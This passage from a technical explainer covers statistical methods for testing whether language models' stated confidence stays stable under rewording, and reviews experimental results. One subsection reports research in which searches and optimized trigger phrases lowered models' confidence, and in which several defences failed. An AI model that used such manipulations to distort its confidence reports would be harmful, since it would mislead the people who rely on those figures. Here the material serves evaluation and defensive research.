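3. For each question, toss a fair coin and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands tails. If the rewording had no effect, the labels "original" and "variant" would be interchangeable, and either sign would be equally likely.
4. Average the differences again. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of B times, for example 10,000.
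5. Calculate the p-value from the number of repetitions whose average is at least as far from zero as T:

p = (1 + number at least as extreme)/(B + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed result itself, so p can never be zero. The usual threshold for calling a shift real is p < 0.05.

With only a few questions, the tester can go through every combination of signs for the shifts. Suppose confidence on six questions shifts by −0.10, −0.05, −0.05, 0, −0.15 and +0.05, an average fall of 0.05. Of the 64 combinations, 16 give an average at least that far from zero, so p = 0.25 and chance is a plausible explanation. If confidence had fallen on all six questions, only two combinations would be as extreme, and p would be 0.03.

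To test for a mixture of rises and falls, a tester can shuffle the individual replies between the two wordings of each question and recompute the average squared difference after each shuffle. Reversing the signs of the differences does not work here, because it leaves their absolute sizes, and so the average squared difference, unchanged. Shuffling also works for a single question with many replies. Chauvin and colleagues use a similar shuffle in their general method for comparing two sets of logprobs.

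### Correcting for many tests

A tester who tries eight kinds of edit at the 0.05 threshold has about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and no edit has any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.00625. Holm's method controls the same risk and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest p-values were 0.002, 0.007 and 0.020, the first two would count as significant under Holm's method, but only the first would under Bonferroni.

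Searching for individual unstable questions takes more replies. With 200 questions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00025, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 750 replies per wording rather than 290. The tester can reduce the total by screening all the questions with a few replies each and then retesting those with large gaps. The retest must use only new replies, because the tester selected the questions for their large gaps in the first set. The correction then needs to cover only the questions retested.

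### Figures that cluster on round numbers

Verbalized confidence looks less noisy, partly because models use so few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of questions.

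This clustering can hide a real change. Suppose a model outputs a confidence of 0.95 on 90% of runs and 0.90 on the other 10%. Two runs on the same input will match 82% of the time, so one control pair will probably show no noise. If a rewording raises the share of 0.90 outputs to 40%, average confidence falls by only 0.015, and no pair differs by more than 0.05. A tester with a tolerance of 0.10 would record no violation, although the model now outputs 0.90 four times as often. Comparing how often each value appears over repeated runs would reveal the change.

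Unchanged confidence figures also weaken the permutation test. If 170 of 200 questions show no difference, reversing their signs has no effect, so the result depends on the other 30.

Averaging several replies restores some detail to the confidence scores. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the five most common scores made up 92% of a Qwen model's single replies, but 45% of its averages over four replies. Weighting each possible digit by its token probability reduced this share to 1% without extra requests, but it requires logprobs. Another option is a scale of 0 to 20, on which every model Dai and Wang tested separated right answers from wrong ones better than on a scale of 0 to 100. They did not test whether the scores were also steadier under rewording.

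### When the tester cannot set the temperature

If a service fixes the temperature above 0, the tester cannot switch off sampling noise. At a temperature of 0, a difference within a control pair would point to batching, hardware or a changed model. At higher temperatures, the tester sees only the combined effect of sampling and these other causes. The border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect changed models also work best at a temperature of 0.

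Some measures stop being useful when run-to-run variation is high. When Nicholson raised the temperature to 0.7, almost every reply from GPT-4o mini was distinct, whether or not the prompt had changed, and the gap between 24% and 57% shrank to one between 99% and 100%. Comparing the stated confidence instead of the whole text avoids this problem.

Control pairs still give a fair comparison when the temperature is fixed, but the test costs more. For a figure with a standard deviation of σ across identical runs, the number of replies needed per wording to detect an average shift of d is about

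n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

Suppose the tester wants to detect a shift of 0.03 in verbalized confidence. If σ is 0.05, this takes about 44 replies per wording. If a lower temperature reduced σ to 0.01, two would be enough.

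## Scoring stability and sensitivity

Testing a model on several wordings of a few hundred questions produces hundreds or thousands of confidence figures, which the tester has to reduce to a few numbers. Different summaries of the same figures can support different conclusions. For example, one summary can be exactly zero even when a quarter of the shifts exceed the tolerance.

### Five ways to summarize shifts

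In the invented results below, a model answered four questions, each in its original wording and in three variants. It gave the same answer to every version of a question. The tolerance is 0.10. The last row shows the average across the four questions, except in the final column, where it shows the total.

| Question | Original | Variants | Mean signed change | Mean absolute change | Standard deviation | Largest gap | Pairs beyond 0.10 |
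|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.80 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2 of 3 |
| All | | | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3 of 12 |

The tester calculates the mean signed change by subtracting the original confidence from each variant's confidence and averaging the results. The rise on question C cancels the fall on question D, so the overall mean is zero. The mean shows whether an edit tends to raise or lower confidence, but a value near zero is not evidence of stability.

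Accuracy is also a net figure, so it can similarly hide changes that offset each other. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions or added typos. Light edits changed 3.18% of the answers from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, because 1.55% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.37% from wrong to right. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small model, with 149 answers going from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right.

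The mean absolute change ignores the direction of each shift, so rises and falls don't cancel out. It gives questions C and D the same score of 0.10, although confidence rose once by 0.30 on C and fell twice by 0.15 on D. C scores worse on the standard deviation and the largest gap, while D scores worse on the share of pairs beyond the tolerance. The tester has to decide whether the size of the shifts or their frequency matters more.

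Two of these statistics also depend on details that a tester should report. The standard deviations in the table divide by the number of figures, four. Some software divides by one fewer, which would raise the result for C from 0.13 to 0.15. The largest gap compares the variants with each other as well as with the original, so it tends to grow as the tester adds variants. If confidence varied only through normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest gap would average about 0.06 for two versions of a question and 0.15 for ten.

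Zhou and colleagues measure how often confidence changes separately from how much it changes. They report the share of confidence figures that changed by more than 0.01, the average size of those changes, and the share that changed by more than 0.2. GPT-4o's confidence changed in 22% of cases and that of InternVL3-14B, an open-weight model, in 62%. But GPT-4o's changes were larger on average (0.13 compared with 0.09), and slightly more of its figures changed by more than 0.2 (7.0% compared with 5.9%). GPT-4o scores higher on a weighted combination of the three numbers (57 compared with 51). Someone who cared only about large changes would prefer InternVL3-14B, so the separate numbers are more useful than the combined score.

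Averaging over questions can also hide large shifts on individual ones. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated 1,000 versions of a medical risk model, each built from a different sample of 5,000 patients. The average risk stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 in 95% of the versions, but the estimates for one patient with a true risk of 0.5 varied by about 0.1 in either direction. They recommend checking the stability of the average, the whole distribution, subgroups and individuals. A tester of confidence can similarly report shifts for each kind of question and list the questions with the largest shifts.

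### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues define three scores for methods of estimating confidence. Their "prompt robustness" measures whether confidence stays the same when the instruction changes. Their "stability" instead measures whether it stays the same when the wording of the answer changes. "Sensitivity" measures whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes.

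Write f(y, x, t) for the confidence that a method assigns to answer y, given question x and instruction t. With N questions, the scores are

prompt robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ SD[f(yₘ, xᵢ, tₘ)], over the instructions tₘ whose answers match the default answer

answer stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ SD[f(y, xᵢ, t)], over the answers y in the largest group with the same meaning

answer sensitivity = (1/N) Σ |Δ(L, S) − Δ(L, L)|

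SD is the standard deviation. To score sensitivity, the tester groups a question's answers by meaning. L is the largest group and S is the smallest, and Δ(L, S) is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from L and an answer from S. Subtracting Δ(L, L), the same average for pairs of answers within L, removes variation unrelated to meaning.

| Score | What stays fixed | What varies | Best result |
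|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | The question and the meaning of the answer | The instruction | 1 |
| Answer stability | The question, the instruction and the meaning of the answer | The wording of the answer | 1 |
| Answer sensitivity | The question and the instruction | The meaning of the answer | High |

For prompt robustness, Xia and colleagues used ten instructions and had the model always pick the most probable token, so that sampling would not add variation. For the other two scores, they used one instruction and sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7.

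Suppose a model gives three answers to the Suez Canal question: "1869" with a confidence of 0.90, "It opened in 1869" with 0.80, and "1859" with 0.50. The first two form the largest group. The standard deviation of their confidences is 0.05, so answer stability is 0.95. The average difference in confidence between the groups is (0.40 + 0.30)/2 = 0.35. Within the largest group, the average difference is 0.05, because the formula also pairs each answer with itself. Answer sensitivity is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

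These calculations don't use the fact that the canal opened in 1869. The tester needs only the confidence figures and a judgment about which answers mean the same thing, so the scores also work for questions whose correct answers are disputed or change over time. However, the sensitivity score would still be 0.30 if the canal had opened in 1859, so it cannot show whether the higher confidence went to the right answer.

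High sensitivity is not always desirable. If two answers are equally likely to be correct, both should get the same confidence, but the score counts this as a failure. The absolute value in the formula can also reward scattered confidence values. Suppose three answers that mean 1869 get 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, and "1859" gets 0.50. The average difference is 0.27 between the groups and 0.36 within the 1869 group. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.09, which the absolute value turns into a sensitivity of +0.09. A tester can avoid this by keeping the sign.

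### Why a high robustness score can hide large swings

Prompt robustness has a minimum value that follows from the tolerance. If no two confidence figures for a question differ by more than ε, their standard deviation is largest when half of them sit at each end of the range. Each figure is then ε/2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is ε/2. If every question meets the tolerance, the average standard deviation is at most ε/2 and

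prompt robustness ≥ 1 − ε/2

Xia and colleagues write this with a strict inequality, but the score equals 1 − ε/2 when the two figures differ by exactly ε on every question. The same limit applies to answer stability. With ε = 0.10, a score below 0.95 proves that at least one question violates the tolerance.

A score above 0.95 does not prove that every question meets it. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model under two instructions. On 95 of them confidence does not move, and on the other five it swings between 0.1 and 0.9. Each of those five has a standard deviation of 0.4, so

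prompt robustness = 1 − (5 × 0.4)/100 = 0.98

The score is comfortably above 0.95 even though five questions exceed the tolerance by a factor of eight. With twelve such questions, it would still be 0.952. If there are ten instructions and only one produces an outlier, the standard deviation of each unstable question falls to 0.24, so 20 of the 100 questions could swing by 0.8 without the score dropping below 0.95.

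Xia and colleagues give an example in which a Mistral model answered a question the same way under all ten instructions, but its verbalized confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five.

Applying the 0.05 limit on standard deviation to each question separately solves the problem only when there are two instructions. With ten instructions, nine confidence values of 0.80 and one of 0.64 have a standard deviation of 0.048, which is within the limit, but the largest gap is 0.16. The safest check is to compare each question's largest gap with the tolerance. In the example with 100 questions, this gives a failure rate of 5%, which is easier to interpret than a score of 0.98.

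### An estimator that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 questions also shows why sensitivity needs its own score. Each question had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each of its ten answers had a probability of 1 − d of being correct. The researchers treated a question's correct answers as sharing one meaning and its wrong answers as sharing another. They scored four hypothetical methods of estimating confidence.

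| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answer stability | Answer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether each answer is correct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows only the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Picks 1 or 0 at random, with 1 likelier on easy questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

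The second method gives all ten answers to a question the same value, 1 − d, so it is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity.

Its AUROC can be derived exactly. Let p = 1 − d be the chance that an answer is correct. Easy questions produce more of the correct answers, so among correct answers p has a density of 2p, and among wrong answers it has a density of 2(1 − p). The chance that a random correct answer gets a higher figure than a random wrong one is

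∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

All of this comes from comparing answers to different questions, so the method could help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but not choose among ten candidate answers to the same question.

The first method's reported sensitivity of 1.00 implies that the average leaves out questions whose ten answers are all right or all wrong, which have only one group of answers. With difficulty spread evenly, each of these cases occurs for 1 question in 11, so counting them as zero would have held the score to about 0.82. A tester should state how many questions a sensitivity score covers, since a model that rarely varies its answers may leave few to score.

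### What a score for unchanged answers leaves out

Prompt robustness has a similar gap because it excludes every instruction that changes the answer. Xia and colleagues kept 88% of instructions on average for TriviaQA, but only 64% for PopQA, on which the models were least accurate.

A stability score based only on unchanged answers tends to drop the questions on which confidence is most likely to move. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers by margin, the difference in probability between its two leading options. Under light edits, the quarter with the smallest margins accounted for 73% to 97% of the answers that went from right to wrong, depending on the model. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found the same tendency in a model that answers questions about medical images. Entropy, which is high when a model divides its probability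 evenly among the options, predicted with an AUROC of 0.823 which answers would change under paraphrase. Probabilities near the middle of the scale also move most when the underlying scores change.

If the score leaves out pairs in which the answer changes, a model can improve its score by changing its answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each worded two ways. Both models keep the same answer and the same confidence on 80 questions, and the other 20 are hard. The first model keeps its answer on all 20 hard questions, but its confidence moves by 0.30 on each, so its mean absolute change is 20 × 0.30/100 = 0.06. The second model changes its answer on 15 of the hard questions, and its confidence moves by 0.30 on the other five. Only 85 pairs remain, so its mean absolute change is 5 × 0.30/85, or about 0.02, and it looks about three times as stable as the first.

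Reporting the flip rate beside the score corrects that impression, since the flip rate is 0% for the first model and 15% for the second. The tester can also count a pair as a failure if the answer changes or the confidence moves beyond the tolerance, in which case both models fail on 20% of pairs.

The flip rate needs a clear definition too. *PSF-Med* (2026), another study of medical image models, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. If each of five paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, this rate would be 23%, while the rate per paraphrase would be 5%. On a subset of 500 questions, the study also calculated the share of all paraphrase pairs that produced different answers. The two measures ranked the models in the same order, so the choice matters most when a tester compares figures from different studies.

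*PSF-Med* also left out between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses because its software could not classify them as yes or no. Many were replies such as "possibly" or "cannot determine". A model that answers "yes" to the original and "cannot determine" to the variant has become less certain, so a tester should count such replies separately.

If answers are marked correct or wrong, the tester can split the flip rate by direction. *Same Question, Different Answers* does this by reporting the share of originally correct answers that became wrong and the share of originally wrong answers that became correct. These percentages have different denominators. If a model got 900 of 1,000 original questions right, 18 changes in each direction would leave its accuracy unchanged but give rates of 2% and 18%.

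### Setting the tolerance from the use

All of these failure rates depend on ε, and a round number such as 0.10 has no special justification. The best way to choose ε is to consider how the confidence figure will be used. Many systems act on an answer if its confidence reaches some threshold and otherwise abstain or call a human. A shift matters to such a system if it moves the confidence across the threshold.

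Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, derives a threshold from costs. The system reads requests for technical support and sends each to one of eight departments. In Gupta's illustration, a correct choice costs nothing, asking a person to sort the ticket costs 1, and a wrong choice costs 5. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, acting on it automatically costs 5(1 − p) on average. This is no more than the cost of a person when

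5(1 − p) ≤ 1, so p ≥ 0.80

Suppose a company applies this threshold to 1,000 tickets, and the model states its confidence in steps of 0.05. The table shows what would happen if rewording moved every stated confidence toward the threshold.

| Original confidence | Tickets | After a shift of 0.05 | After a shift of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90, automatic | 0.85, automatic |
| 0.90 | 250 | 0.85, automatic | 0.80, automatic |
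| 0.85 | 100 | 0.80, automatic | 0.75, now goes to a person |
| 0.70 | 50 | 0.75, still goes to a person | 0.80, now automatic |

With a tolerance of 0.05, no accepted shift can change how the company handles a ticket. With a tolerance of 0.10, accepted shifts could change the handling of 150 tickets, or 15%, so the company should choose 0.05. If most of its tickets had a confidence of 0.80, even 0.05 would be too large. The tester can also skip the tolerance and count the shifts that change how a ticket is handled, which avoids penalizing a harmless shift from 0.95 to 0.85.

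A medical risk model's estimates can vary widely without changing a patient's risk group. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with an estimated risk of 0.20 had estimates between 0.10 and 0.30 when the researchers rebuilt the model on resampled data. The threshold for high risk was 0.08, so the child stayed in the high-risk group throughout.

For a question with many wordings, the tester can borrow a measure from Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They retrained a model many times and calculated how often two of its versions would lead to different decisions about the same patient. If k of B wordings put the confidence at or above the threshold, the share of pairs that disagree is

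2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1))

With seven of ten wordings above the threshold and three below, it is 42/90, or 47%.

Some crossings cost more than others. If an answer's true chance of being correct is p, making the worse of the two decisions about a ticket costs an extra 5|p − 0.80|. For a ticket with p = 0.85, a drop in confidence to 0.75 sends it to a person unnecessarily, at an extra cost of 0.25. For a ticket with p = 0.95, the same mistake costs an extra 0.75. A company can weight crossings by this extra cost if it wants to save money, but should count them all equally if it wants to treat identical requests alike.

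The threshold of 0.80 relies on confidence being calibrated. Gupta found that GPT-4o mini, with a few examples in its prompt, gave a confidence of 1.000 to every one of 1,000 tickets and got 45.9% right, so no ticket would fall below the threshold. At Gupta's costs, acting on all those answers would cost about 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 for sending every ticket to a person. After Gupta corrected the confidence scores using 500 marked tickets, every answer had a confidence of 0.48 and would go to a person. Without marked answers, a tester cannot check whether a company's threshold is sensible, but can still check whether rewording moves confidence across it.

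Some systems use several cut-offs. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares two approaches. One recalibrates the model's confidence and uses a single cut-off, and the other leaves the confidence alone and uses a separate cut-off for each group of items. The two saved almost the same amount. With separate cut-offs, a tester has to compare each shift in confidence with the cut-off for its own group.

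Xia and colleagues recommend prompt robustness for question-answering systems, so that the systems abstain consistently as developers revise their prompts. For choosing among candidate answers, they recommend stability and sensitivity. In that setting, a shift in confidence matters if it changes which candidate comes first, so no fixed threshold applies. For example, if two candidates have confidences of 0.82 and 0.79, a drop of 0.04 in the first puts the second ahead.

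A tolerance derived in this way may be smaller than the variation between identical runs. Raising the tolerance would make the test easier to pass, but tickets would still cross the threshold by chance. The company could instead average several replies per ticket, or send every ticket near the threshold to a person.

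## What experiments have found

Ordinary rewording of a prompt usually changes a model's stated confidence by a few percentage points on average. When researchers search for edits that lower confidence, they find drops of 10 to 20 percentage points on between a quarter and a half of the questions. These results are compatible because the first describes a typical edit and the second describes the worst of many attempts. Neither result shows that stated confidence is accurate, and in several experiments the most stable confidence scores were the least informative.

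### Rewording the instructions

In the broadest comparison, Xia and colleagues applied ten methods of estimating confidence to eleven language models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four sets: SciQ (science), TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). They could use only five of the methods on GPT-4o because the others need information the service doesn't return.

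The table gives average scores on SciQ for five of the ten methods. Robustness is to changes in the answering instruction, and sensitivity is to changes in the answer's meaning.

| Method | What it uses | Prompt robustness | Answer sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The figure the model writes | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Token probability | The probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
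| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model rates its answer | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal state at the end of the answer | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| P(IK) | The model's internal state at the end of the question | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

If a method's score hardly changes with a new instruction, it also tends to hardly change with a new answer. P(IK) is the extreme case because it estimates whether the model knows the answer before the model writes one, so it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. It still ranked first when Xia and colleagues averaged each method's rankings across six measures.

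SAPLMA reads the model's hidden state at the last token, so trivial differences in how an answer ends can change its confidence estimate. When a Llama model answered a question about lenses, SAPLMA gave "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and "Concave" 1.00.

The experiment's design made it easy for verbalized confidence to look robust. The model first answered the question, then received a separate request for a confidence figure. Xia and colleagues reworded only the first message and compared confidence only when the answers matched, so the model was rating nearly the same text each time. They suggest that this explains the high score. When they reworded the request for a figure instead, confidence varied more, as described earlier, and average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble with those rewordings, especially when they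 had to pick a phrase such as "Likely" from a lettered list.

Larger models did slightly better on robustness, stability and sensitivity, but the trend differed between methods and model families. For verbalized confidence, size generally improved robustness and stability but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. GPT-4o's verbalized confidence had a robustness of 0.962, below the average for all the models, and a sensitivity of 0.109, about twice the average.

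Even when verbalized confidence changed with the answer, the change had little to do with which answer was right. Xia and colleagues compared pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong with pairs in which only one was right. A useful method should give confidence scores that differ more in the second kind of pair. Sensitivity rose from 0.231 in the first kind to 0.347 in the second for P(True), but only from 0.084 to 0.089 for verbalized confidence.

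Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, made this comparison more directly on two models with 3 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one, and measured how strongly the model then favoured high confidence figures over low ones. The preference for high figures grew on some questions, barely changed on others, and fell sharply on a third group, where the model favoured high confidence more for its own wrong answer than for the correct one.

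Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated confidence figures to a small set of components in the middle and later layers of each model. Largely the same components mattered for all three question sets, which may help explain why stated confidence stays high across very different questions. However, two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Rewording the material to be judged

Zhou and colleagues tested models in the role of examiner. Fourteen models graded the steps in worked solutions to 1,200 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and gave a probability that each step was correct. The researchers then used synonyms, new grammar or altered images, with one kind of change per problem. Their combined score, mentioned earlier, weights the share of figures that changed (r), the average size of those changes (m) and the share of large changes (b):

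score = 0.4(1 − r) + 0.4(1 − 5m) + 0.2(1 − 5b)

A model whose confidence never changed would score 100, and the fourteen models scored between 50 and 81. The top scorer, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, changed 16% of its confidence figures, by 0.06 on average, and only 0.04% of them moved by more than 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off made large changes most often, at 9.1%. With reasoning switched on, the share was about 5%.

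Grammatical changes disturbed confidence more than synonyms or altered images did. The difficulty of the problem made little difference. Larger models were not consistently more stable. In the InternVL3 family, the score fell from 77 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 50 for the 38-billion-parameter one. Xia and colleagues found mild and uneven gains with size, so size is a poor guide to how stable a model's confidence will be.

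The score can miss a reversed verdict because it measures confidence in whichever verdict the model gives. If a rewording moves the probability that a step is correct from 0.9 to 0.1, the verdict reverses but the score doesn't change.

The same problem affects Karanam and Bhargav's test of a sentiment classifier. Average confidence moved by 0.0005 to 0.0045 under the edits meant to preserve meaning. Changing word order moved it least but flipped the most labels, on 3.5% of the texts, or about seven of the 200 reviews. If each flip lowered the probability of the original label by 0.9, those seven reviews alone would shift the average by about 0.03, roughly sixty times the reported 0.0005.

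The word-order edits produced some broken sentences, such as "seems it like i have been waiting", so some of the flips may not reflect a flaw in the classifier. The classifier switched its label on only 28.5% of the negated texts, but some of those texts may also have been broken.

### Searching for edits that lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu tested how far a model's stated confidence could fall when software searched for edits that lowered it. They took 200 questions from each of three sets, one of them medical, and the software tried one edit after another on each question. One search used synonyms, swaps of neighbouring words and deletions, and another added random typos.

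They also measured confidence in four ways. In the first three, the model gave a figure with a direct answer, gave one after reasoning step by step, or rated each step and then gave an overall figure. In the fourth, they averaged the figures from several sampled replies. The table shows the results of the word edits, averaged over the question sets and the four methods.

| Model | Average drop, all questions | Questions with a drop | Average drop on those questions | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
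|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% | 32.5% |

The first row combines confidence drops of about 10 points for Llama-3-8B and about 5 for GPT-3.5. Random typos lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by about 8 points overall, with drops on 38% of questions. For GPT-4o, a search that included typo-like edits found more drops in confidence than the word edits did, averaging 12 points on 47% of questions.

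The effect of the word edits depended heavily on how the model was asked for its confidence. When GPT-3.5 answered TruthfulQA questions directly and stated its confidence alongside the answer, the edits lowered average confidence from 94.1% to 93.4% and affected only 9% of questions. When it rated its confidence in each step first, average confidence fell from 68.8% to 58.7%, with drops on 58.5% of questions. Confidence scores near the top of the scale were generally harder to change.

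Edits to the system prompt, which tells the model how to answer and state its confidence, had a larger effect than edits to the question. For the direct and step-by-step methods, the word edits lowered confidence by an average of 11 points when made to the system prompt and about 5 when made to the question. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that verbalized confidence depends more on how the tester asks for it than on how the tester asks for the answer.

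Obadinma and Zhu also tried optimized trigger phrases, which lowered average confidence by up to 29.5 points in one setting but had little effect in many others. On Llama-3-8B, the defences they tested against these phrases mostly failed. Two filters let most of the harmful prompts through. A third defence paraphrased each prompt before the model received it, and a fourth, SmoothLLM, altered the text at random. Both changed confidence on many prompts but did not reliably restore it to its original level.

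The researchers also applied the paraphrasing defence to prompts with no trigger phrase, which incidentally tested how stable confidence is. Paraphrasing changed the confidence figure for 34% to 92% of those prompts, depending on the question set and the way of asking. Average confidence moved by less than 8 points in eight of nine settings and rose by about 25 points in the ninth. The percentages count changes of any size, so many of the changes may be small, but they show that ordinary paraphrases can change confidence even when nobody searches for ones that do.

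Because a search keeps the lowest of many confidence readings, it can also select an edit whose reading was low only by chance, so that edit needs a retest with new replies. Retesting matters most for Obadinma and Zhu's sampled method, in which replies vary by design. The word edits lowered that method's confidence scores on 47% to 67% of questions.

### Why averages and searches disagree

The number of attempts explains much of the difference. If each rewording has a chance q of causing a large drop, and the attempts are independent, then the share of questions on which at least one of n rewordings succeeds is

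share = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each rewording of a question has a 3% chance of lowering a model's confidence by 0.30 and otherwise does nothing. A tester who tries one rewording per question will find an average drop of 0.009. A tester who tries twenty on the same model and keeps the largest drop for each question will find a drop of 0.30 on 46% of the questions.

Xia and colleagues found that P(True) had an average robustness of 0.95 across all models on SciQ, but it varied widely in some individual cases. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly answered "the anode" to a chemistry question under all ten instructions. Its stated confidence was always 0.95, but its P(True) score was 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five. For the Mistral model whose stated confidence split evenly between 0 and 1, P(True) ranged from 0.01 to 0.84.

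The studies also differ in which pairs they count. Xia and colleagues dropped every pair in which the answer changed. Obadinma and Zhu kept those pairs and found that the largest changes in confidence came when the answer also changed. Some of their edits deleted words, which can justify lower confidence.

Obadinma and Zhu's work contains results of both kinds. Before running their searches, they tried a published set of altered sentences that other researchers had designed to cause errors in sentiment classifiers, without trying to affect confidence. Average confidence fell by 5% at most. However, the altered sentences also reduced accuracy, so some fall in confidence was justified.

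They then deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more often as more words were deleted. Average confidence rose and fell but stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even when most of the question was gone. Most questions are unanswerable in that state, so a sound confidence figure should have fallen sharply. This suggests that some of the stability in ordinary tests comes from confidence figures that depend only weakly on the question.

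The appropriate measure depends on who chooses the wording. Ordinary users do not search for damaging phrasings, so the relevant measure for them is the share of typical rewordings that break the tolerance. At a rate of 3%, a service that handles a million questions a day would still produce 30,000 large errors in confidence daily. If someone could profit from lowering a model's confidence, for instance to force cases into human review, the result of a search for damaging phrasings is more relevant.

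### Does instability predict error?

Wrong answers changed more often than right ones in every row of the table of word edits. With GPT-4o, 32.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 13.3% of right ones. A tester without an answer key could therefore use a changed answer as a warning that the model may be wrong.

A changed answer is still weak evidence of an error when a model is usually right. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and its answers change at GPT-4o's rates. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong and 65 of those change. Of the 800 right answers, 106 change. So 38% of the 171 answers that change were originally wrong, compared with 20% of all answers and 16% of those that stay the same.

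The pattern also has exceptions. In Obadinma and Zhu's test of Llama-3-8B's sampled answers to TruthfulQA, a synonym search changed 69% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. Jung and Chang's results for small models on mathematical problems match the averages, since most of their information about wrong answers came from the edit that preserved the correct answer.

These results concern answers that change. They do not show that a shift in confidence with the same answer predicts error, and the comparisons between whole methods and models give little reason to expect it. Xia and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how often two scores put pairs of results in the same order. Pooling all models and methods within each question set, they found these average correlations with prompt robustness:

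| Compared with prompt robustness | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | −0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.02 |
| AUROC | −0.33 |
| Answer sensitivity | −0.47 |
| Model's accuracy | 0.05 |

Robustness had almost no relation to calibration or accuracy. More robust methods tended to have lower AUROC, meaning they were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues' results show a similar tendency among models. Across their fourteen models, the rank correlation between robustness and calibration error is 0.59, so models with steadier confidence tended to have larger calibration errors. For example, MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored 68 for robustness and had an expected calibration error of 0.45, while GPT-4o scored 57 and had an error of 0.02. The correlation is rough because there are only fourteen models, and several are from the same family.

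Models that were more sensitive to mistakes also tended to be less robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave correct steps a probability 48 points higher than faulty ones on average, but had a middling robustness of 63. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a robustness of 75, but separated correct from faulty steps by only 3 points, so its robustness would be of little use to someone looking for mistakes.

The forecasting work by Paleka and colleagues seems to contradict this, because their more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. One likely reason is that a forecaster gives the probability of a stated event, so a reversal of opinion always shows up as a large shift. Their rules also go beyond paraphrases and include the negation check, which most forecasters that always give the same probability would fail, so the rules can measure something closer to skill.

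Paleka and colleagues' repair of inconsistent forecasts did not improve accuracy, so consistency may accompany skill in forecasters without causing it. If a developer trains or adjusts a model to pass a consistency check, the check could become a weaker indicator of the model's skill.

### From older models to current ones

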